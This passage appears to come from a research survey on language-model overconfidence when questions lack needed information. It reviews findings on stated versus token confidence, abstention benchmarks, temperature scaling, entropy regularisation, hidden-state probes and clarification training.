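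A model's stated confidence can be far higher than the token probability of the same answer. With the correct option removed, Mistral's stated confidence averaged 1.00 and its token probability 0.66, while GPT-4o's averages were close, at 0.86 and 0.88. The gap was even larger for LLaMA-3, at 0.97 and 0.28, but the 0.28 is suspicious. The most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 0.25, so an average of 0.28 would mean that the model was almost indifferent between the options on nearly every question. LLaMA-3's reported error rates are also inconsistent, because the share of confident errors (82.8%) exceeds the share of all errors (79.8%). GPT-5 could not be compared because the service that provided it returned no token probabilities.

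### Underspecified questions in ordinary benchmarks

Missing information also affects benchmarks that weren't designed to test how models handle it. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) comes from a question in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The question doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The reference answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

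In one study, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, classified 3,824 questions from four datasets as complete or underspecified. The share it labeled underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA to 53.4% in FRAMES. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 71% of one set of test questions and 77% of a smaller set that an expert had checked. It also mislabeled some difficult questions as underspecified. For example, it flagged a question about the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811, because historians disagree about the disease.

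Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions to be more specific. Each model answered the questions the other had rewritten. The figures are F1 scores.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
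| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues found that rewriting questions to add information raised scores in seven of the eight comparisons. However, the models that rewrote the questions had seen the correct answers and could add details that led to them, so Huang and colleagues present the gains as an upper limit. The rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out simple copying but not hints. The result is consistent with Sadi and colleagues' finding that removing information lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not measure confidence.

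If a benchmark includes the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" and accepts only "Manchester City", a model that asks which championship the user means gets no points.

### Reasoning models and missing premises

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a user says their dog was prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. A reply counts as abstaining if it avoids a definite answer, such as by asking for the weight or pointing out that the dose depends on it. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

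The abstention rate was almost 100% on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, and close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Underspecified questions were among those that remained difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the best models on average. The language model Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

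Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The two abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models. Letting them reason longer generally improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks but made them abstain even less.

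To test mathematics, the researchers copied problems from standard benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. A shortened problem might read only "How many apples does she have left?" The reasoning models did worse here too, although developers train them specifically on mathematics. They often invented the missing information, and they sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their own reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also reports that reasoning models are worse at abstaining, and that their internal states often reflect that a problem has no solution even when their reply gives one.

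Experiments with Tülu 3, a series of models released at each stage of training, suggest that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess. Training as a whole made the models abstain more often than the pretrained model, but not on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. The last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, made them abstain less often. This is the most direct evidence for this idea because the reward is used in training, not just to score models on a leaderboard, but it comes from one series of small models.

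We can't tell from these results how the models Sadi and colleagues tested would behave with more reasoning. The two reasoning models in AbstentionBench are modified versions of older open-weight models, and models trained with newer methods may handle missing information differently.

### Instructions that arrive over several turns

In a conversation, missing information may arrive later. Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that language models do much worse when users reveal their instructions bit by bit than when they give them all at once, according to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026). Kamiński and colleagues used the same kind of conversation to measure how often models answer too soon.

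One study built 423 conversations around school mathematics, short Python functions and sentences that had to express given data. The user revealed one requirement per turn, and the conversation counted as underspecified until the model had everything it needed. The study tested four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A simulated user answered any clarifying questions with the requirements still missing.

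| Model | Answered too early | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% | 76.4% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 99% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 50.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92% | 81.1% |

Models almost always answered before they had enough information. But in a version of the experiment that prompted them to ask questions at certain points, conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, because the models revised their answers when the remaining requirements arrived. A premature answer harms the user only if they act on it or never supply the missing detail. A single underspecified question is therefore more dangerous than a conversation in which the details arrive later, because a user who doesn't realize they left something out has no reason to send another message.

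The conversations are artificial, and real users rarely reveal their requirements one at a time in random order. Kamiński and colleagues measured whether answers came too early, not how certain they sounded.

### What carries over from the classifiers

Language models show some of the same tendency to keep an answer after a question loses an essential word. Sadi and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison with input reduction. When a model answered the complete question correctly and also attempted the incomplete one, its two answers matched about two thirds of the time. Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that preserved the answer, but Sadi and colleagues did not, so such a search can't explain this rate. However, the rate excludes every case in which the model asked for clarification, and in some questions the remaining words were probably enough to find the answer.

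Chat models also do several things that the DrQA reader could not. They asked for the missing referent on about a third of the questions, they hedged somewhat more when it was missing, and GPT-5 lowered its stated confidence when the correct option was removed. These reactions are still too weak and too rare.

The central measurement in the classifier experiments has no equivalent yet for language models answering underspecified questions. Feng and colleagues compared the model's probability for the same answer before and after they removed words from the question. Sadi and colleagues removed the referent but had no probabilities, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues had probabilities for most of their models but left the questions intact. Asking a model both versions of Sadi and colleagues' questions while recording its token probabilities and a stated percentage would show whether its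 confidence falls and, if it does, whether the drop appears in what the model says. None of these studies tested whether a chat model can become more confident as a question gets shorter, as the DrQA reader did when its question was reduced to "did".

The evidence also covers a limited set of models. The closed models tested on questions with missing information are GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 was tested on the medical test and SimpleQA, whose questions are complete, and on the single question about "PGGB". Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested only on SimpleQA. None of these studies tested a flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026, so the most recent results on missing referents come from open-weight models such as Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super.

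## What lowers unwarranted confidence, and at what cost

A remedy for overconfidence on incomplete input has to lower confidence more on incomplete inputs than on complete ones. Making a model less confident about everything may improve its average calibration, but users still can't tell which answers lack support. Remedies can also make the model less accurate or cause it to decline questions it could have answered.

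### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Dividing the model's scores by a temperature T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and dividing by a T below 1 concentrates them. One chooses T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training, without changing the model's weights. The highest score stays highest after the division, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

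Temperature scaling works well on complete inputs. When Guo and colleagues applied it to their 110-layer image classifier for CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. The error fell from 6.63% to 1.84% for a classifier of movie reviews, and from 8.02% to 4.11% for one that sorts news articles into twenty categories. However, they assume that the held-out examples and the test examples come from the same distribution.

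Suppose an entailment model gives the scores 4, 0 and 0 both to a whole hypothesis and to a fragment of it, so its confidence is 0.96 in both cases. At a temperature of 2 the scores become 2, 0 and 0, and both confidences drop to 0.79, which leaves the two inputs as hard to tell apart as before. Feng and colleagues make the same objection, that temperature scaling fits the confidences as a whole and so doesn't correct individual inputs such as fragments. A fragment can even keep a higher confidence than the question it came from. If the Tesla passage offered only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence from 0.78 to 0.65 for the whole question and from 0.91 to 0.76 for "did".

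Adding fragments to the held-out data doesn't solve this. Suppose half of the held-out examples are whole hypotheses and half are fragments, and the model gives every example the scores 4, 0 and 0. It is right on 96% of the whole hypotheses and 40% of the fragments, so its overall accuracy is 68%. The loss is lowest at a temperature of 2.76, which gives every example a confidence of 0.68. The calibration error is then zero, but the model is underconfident by 0.28 on the whole hypotheses and overconfident by 0.28 on the fragments.

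Fragments found by input reduction would be an especially bad choice of held-out data for setting the temperature, because every fragment of a correctly answered question counts as correct. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that when a classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the best temperature is zero, which drives its confidence to 1. They suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above to prevent this.

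Mattei and Loureiro also describe extensions in which a neural network computes a separate temperature for each input. Such a network could in principle give the single word "dancing" a different temperature from a whole sentence. But it would have to learn the difference from examples of incomplete input, which ordinary datasets lack.

### Rewarding uncertainty on fragments

Feng and colleagues supplied such examples and changed the model itself. Their method, entropy regularisation, rewards the model for spreading its probabilities out on fragments. Entropy measures the spread:

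H(p) = −[p(1) log p(1) + … + p(K) log p(K)]

With three labels, the entropy is highest, at 1.10, when each label has a probability of one third. For the scores 4, 0 and 0, it is 0.18.

The researchers ran input reduction on every training example. When the search found several equally short fragments of one example, they kept them all. Then they fine-tuned the trained model to maximise

sum over whole examples of log f(y | x) + λ × sum over fragments of H(f(· | fragment))

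The first term is the ordinary likelihood objective. The second depends only on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, not on the correct label. Training alternated between the two, with two batches of whole examples followed by two batches of fragments. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI. This small weight may understate the influence of the fragments, because each term had its own Adam optimizer, and the size of Adam's steps depends little on the overall scale of the gradient.

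The table compares the models before and after this fine-tuning. The SNLI figures for accuracy and length cover all three labels.

| Task | Model accuracy | Words per fragment | Human score on fragments | Preferred the fragment to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70% → 62.75% |
| SNLI, entailment | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 27.66 → 32.37 | 42.31% → 50.62% |
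| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.66 → 50.50 | 50.64% → 58.94% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.60 → 63.90 | 49.87% → 56.92% |
| Visual questions | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60% → 61.88% |

Accuracy on whole inputs hardly changed, and the fragments became longer, likely because when the probabilities are nearly even, deleting one more word easily changes the top answer, so input reduction stops sooner. The Tesla question, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", on which the model's confidence was 0.52. The fragment "Who the defeat the" became "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a reader of the passage can answer.

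Some of the improvement in the human scores must come from length, since people saw more words. Feng and colleagues accounted for this in the preference test by making new random deletions that matched the longer fragments. On SQuAD, the share of people who preferred the fragment rose from 53.70% to 62.75%, so the fragments had become more informative than random words. The evidence for SNLI is weaker, because human accuracy averaged over the labels rose only from 47.0% to 48.9%, which could be chance.

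These measures show that the model's answer changes sooner as words are removed, but not that its confidence now matches its chance of being right. For the hypothesis about two men dancing, the fragment was "dancing" before fine-tuning, with a confidence of 0.706, and "two man dancing" afterward, with a slightly higher confidence of 0.717. The newer confidence is much easier to defend, because the premise describes a man and a woman. But Feng and colleagues report confidences after fine-tuning only for individual examples like this one, and they found the new fragments with the same search that had produced the training fragments.

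They also tried a substitute that required less computation, fine-tuning on inputs with random words deleted until the lengths matched. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the fragments. Random deletion may rarely leave the words on which a model is most confident, so the penalty would seldom apply to them.

Random deletion may still be useful despite this failure. Input reduction searches for the worst cases, so it can find exceptions even when a model has become less confident on most incomplete inputs. When Hase and colleagues trained models on inputs with randomly hidden words, confidence on small sets of SNLI words fell well below confidence on the complete input. Their models had to predict the original labels of the shortened examples, whereas Feng and colleagues rewarded uncertainty regardless of the label.

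### The effect on other datasets

Longpre and colleagues tested whether a model trained this way also does better on new kinds of question. They added the penalty from the start of fine-tuning, shuffled together equal numbers of whole questions and fragments, and used a single optimizer with λ set to 0.1. Fragments again became more readable, with people's F1 score on BERT's SQuAD fragments rising from 41.6 to 60.7.

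The next table shows how the BERT models' F1 scores changed. "Other datasets" is an average with its 95% confidence interval, and the last column is for SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence added.

| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
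| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

The penalty barely reduced a model's performance on the dataset it was trained on, as Feng and colleagues had found. F1 fell by 2.7 points on average on other datasets, and by 0.6 on adversarial SQuAD. For three of the six training sets, the drop on other datasets could be due to chance, but models trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points.

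These differences may arise because, in some datasets, a word or two of the question and the passage are often enough to find the right answer. In those cases, nearly even probabilities are the wrong target, and the penalty trains the model to disregard useful evidence. When Longpre and colleagues randomly deleted all but a word or two of each question, a model trained and tested on SearchQA still scored 45.7 F1. The corresponding scores were 38.4 for Natural Questions, 32.2 for TriviaQA, 26.4 for SQuAD and 17.8 for HotpotQA. The losses on other datasets follow nearly the same order, but with only five datasets to compare, this explanation is no more than plausible.

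### Altered questions as training data

For altered questions, such as the one about Robert Oppenheimer, the right output is usually "no answer", so Welbl and colleagues could train on them with an ordinary likelihood loss:

total loss = loss on original examples + 0.25 × loss on altered questions labeled "no answer"

Data augmentation and adversarial training both made the altered questions by replacing named entities. Data augmentation chose replacements at random, while adversarial training ran a small search during training for replacements that raised the current model's confidence in its old answer. The table shows how often a later search still succeeded against BERT Large on SQuAD 2.0, along with the model's F1 scores on ordinary test questions.

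| Training | Attack success, 32 candidates per step | Attack success, 256 candidates per step | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Augmentation with random replacements and adversarial training both helped a lot, but augmentation worked better. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfitted to the attacks on its training questions. Both methods also helped against entities that had never appeared as replacements in training. With those entities, the larger search succeeded for 51.7% of questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training.

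Augmentation lowered the score on answerable questions by 4.9 points, although the researchers say that the defences did not sacrifice standard performance. Their claim is true of the overall F1 score because about half of the test questions are unanswerable, and the model gained almost as much on those. If 90% of the questions were answerable, the same model's overall score would fall from about 77 to 73.

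The effect on performance varies between datasets. On NewsQA, augmentation with a smaller BERT model reduced the success rate of the larger search from 37.3% to 20.8% and slightly raised F1 on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Adversarial training reduced the success rate only to 29.1% and lowered F1 on answerable questions by 2.7 points.

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether training on altered questions helps a model whose training data allow a shortcut. They trained on SQuAD questions whose paragraphs contained only one person, date or number that could be the answer. A model can answer these by finding, for example, the only number in the paragraph and ignoring the rest of the question. The test paragraphs contained several candidates of the right type. The last column shows a control in which ordinary training and test data came from the same mixture.

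| Answer type | Ordinary training | With altered questions | No difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The gain was largest for numbers, at 10.9 F1, but even there it closed only a third of the gap to the control.

Training on altered questions improved performance on a new kind of test, whereas the entropy penalty tended to reduce it. The two methods can have opposite effects because they add very different training inputs. A fragment may retain words that support the answer, and the penalty discourages the model from using them. An altered question usually contains a name that doesn't fit the passage, and its correct label is usually "no answer", so the model learns to check the name.

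The tests also differ in how much a model needs the details of the question. Welbl and colleagues chose paragraphs with several candidate answers, so a model had to use those details. On some of the datasets that Longpre and colleagues used, a model can do fairly well without them. Both studies tested SQuAD-trained models on SQuAD passages with distracting sentences, and both found improvements. The entropy penalty raised F1 by 3.1 points, and training on altered questions raised it by 3.7 and 1.6 points on two versions of the test.

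### Product of experts

A different approach targets dataset artefacts such as the link between "sleeping" and "contradiction". In a product of experts, one first trains a hypothesis-only model, then multiplies its probability for each label by the main model's and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(k) = main(k) × partial(k) / sum over labels j of main(j) × partial(j)

The main model trains on the likelihood loss of this combined prediction, while the hypothesis-only model stays fixed. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

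Suppose the main model still gives each label a probability of one third, and the hypothesis-only model gives "contradiction" 0.84 because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". If "contradiction" is correct, the gradient for its score in the main model is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, compared with −0.67 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from this example. If the premise describes someone asleep and the correct label is "entailment", which the hypothesis-only model gave 0.08, the gradient for that score is −0.92, so the main model learns most from examples in which the hypothesis is misleading.

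Despite its title, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, published in April 2026, uses a different method. Mathew multiplies no probabilities, but weights each SNLI training example by

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + a small constant)

and divides by the average weight. Here c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence. The weight is low whenever this confidence is high, even if the hypothesis-only model is wrong. The method therefore also plays down the misleading examples that a real product of experts would emphasise.

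Accuracy on complete SNLI pairs fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. However, some of the figures are inconsistent. Agreement can't be 45.00% if the hypothesis-only model is 57.7% accurate, the higher of the two figures Mathew gives, because both models would then be right on at least 46.8% of the examples. For hypothesis-only confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the formula gives weights in a ratio of about 3.7 to 1, but the weights Mathew lists are 2.74 and 0.27, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Mathew also describes the comparison of different exponents as simulated.

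Even if the figures were sound, they would provide little evidence about overconfidence. Mathew plots the model's confidence for right and wrong predictions but gives no calibration error, and the main model receives only complete inputs.

*Mind the Trade-off* (2020), an earlier paper on debiasing, compared the expected calibration error of several models, including an ordinary BERT model, a product of experts and a model trained with confidence regularisation, which the paper introduced. This method trains a model on a teacher model's probabilities, adjusted according to how well a deliberately biased model does on each example. The trained model was less confident on pairs of sentences that share many words, a common misleading cue, and its remaining confident predictions were more likely to be right.

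*Mind the Trade-off* also describes a drawback of discounting easy examples. The biased model got 53% of all examples right with confidence above 0.8, so a product of experts learns little from more than half of the data. This helps explain why such models lose some accuracy on ordinary test examples. But the calibration results again concern complete pairs. Training a model to rely less on a word in the hypothesis doesn't guarantee its confidence will fall when the premise is missing.

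### Reading missing information from hidden states

A language model may represent the fact that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Researchers can look for this information with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the vector that represents a token at a given layer. The probe takes the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt and computes

p(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

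Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, using prompts labeled as answerable or unanswerable. The language model doesn't change, and it doesn't have to write a reply.

According to Kamiński and colleagues, Slobodkin and colleagues found in 2023 that such probes carry over between several datasets of questions about passages. Kamiński and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2026 with six open-weight models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They measured by AUROC how well the probes separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Probes trained on one dataset of math problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. Probes transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts from a passage, scored 0.77 to 0.90.

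The probes picked up more than suspicious wording. In MuSiQue, each question appears once with the paragraph it needs and once with a similar paragraph that lacks the answer. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.48 there, no better than chance.

Probes did not transfer reliably between different kinds of missing information. At one choice of layer, transfer scores between the math datasets and MuSiQue ranged from 0.17, which means the probe mostly ranked the questions the wrong way round, to 0.90. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the math datasets.

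Kamiński and colleagues then used the probes to gate answers from four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. If the estimated probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.5, the gate replaces the model's answer with a fixed refusal. The figures below are the share of questions handled correctly, meaning the system answered an answerable question correctly or refused an unanswerable one.

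| Model | Plain generation | One-line instruction to abstain | Probe gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.8% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 37.8% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.7% | 66.3% | 60.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.5% | 58.2% | 51.5% |

The gate did much better than plain generation but worse than adding a single sentence to the prompt, because a threshold learned on some datasets was badly wrong for others. For Qwen and Granite, the only models examined in this way, the gate refused 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Half of the math problems were solvable, so the gate must have refused at least 88% of those. Within most datasets, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance.

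### Asking at the right moment

In conversations, the gate made the model ask a clarifying question instead of refusing. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early in most conversations, so Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on conversations. They tested these on other conversations, with a simulated user answering the model's questions.

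Of the turns on which the gate intervened, 74% to 88% were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% when questions were asked at random times. The gate intervened on 68% to 90% of all underspecified turns. The table shows how often conversations ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
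| Instruction to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Recap of all requirements before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate that knows the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

The probe gate significantly improved results over plain generation for Granite and Gemma, worsened them for Qwen and had no clear effect on Ministral. It never beat the recap, which requires no probe. Perfect detection would have added at most eight points, so the main weakness is how the models use the answers to their questions. A gate that had the model keep asking until the user had nothing left to reveal did better than the probe gate for every model, but it only works if the number of requirements is known in advance.

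The gate can be judged by how often it prevents premature answers, which matters to users who act on the first answer, as well as by correctness at the end of a conversation. It reduced the share of conversations with a premature answer from 98% to 43% for Qwen and from 94% to 23% for Gemma.

The precision of 74% to 88% also depends on how often information is missing. In conversations where roughly 57% of turns were underspecified, the gate for Qwen caught 75% of those turns with 88% precision. These figures imply that it also asked a question on about 14% of the turns that didn't need one. If only 10% of turns were underspecified and the gate otherwise behaved the same, its precision would fall to about 38%, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

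### Training models to ask or abstain

Training the language model itself could teach it to change its response when it notices that information is missing, but ordinary reinforcement learning may not be enough. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models answered solvable questions well but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The paper also describes training two open reasoning models, with 30 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, a method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. After training, the models still sometimes recognised that a question was underspecified but kept reasoning and gave a definite answer.

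*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewarding efficient reasoning. This fits the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models abstain less when they reason for longer. If a model tends to invent a missing number during long reasoning, rewarding it for stopping sooner gives it less opportunity to do so.

Abstaining protects the user from an unsupported answer, but a good clarifying question also leads to a supported one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method, CIGAsk, therefore rewards the choice of when to ask separately from the quality of the question. For the quality, a second language model with fixed weights estimates how much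 the user's reply helps:

information gain = log p(correct answer | with the reply) − log p(correct answer | without the reply)

For the question "Of which tribe was this chief?", the fixed model might give the correct tribe a probability of 0.3. If the model in training asks which chief the user means, the reply might raise that probability to 0.9, a gain of log 3, or about 1.10. If it instead asks "Can you tell me more?" and the user's reply adds nothing, the gain is zero.

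This reward alone can't teach a model when to ask, because a reply might slightly raise the probability even for a query that was already clear. CIGAsk adds a reward or penalty at the end of the exchange, depending on whether the query was labeled ambiguous. The method thus needs training queries with both a known answer and an ambiguity label.

Questions also take up the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort users choose to put in. It builds on research in which a question's value depends on what its answer would change. For example, one earlier method simulates users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request and uses their answers to choose between clarifying questions.

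A model trained to abstain or ask for clarification on underspecified questions also needs to be tested on complete ones, since a model that declines everything would abstain on every underspecified question. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are underspecified, and a trained model asks for clarification on 16 of them and on 8 of the 80 complete ones. It asks about 80% of the underspecified questions and 10% of the complete ones, but 8 of its 24 requests, a third, are unnecessary.
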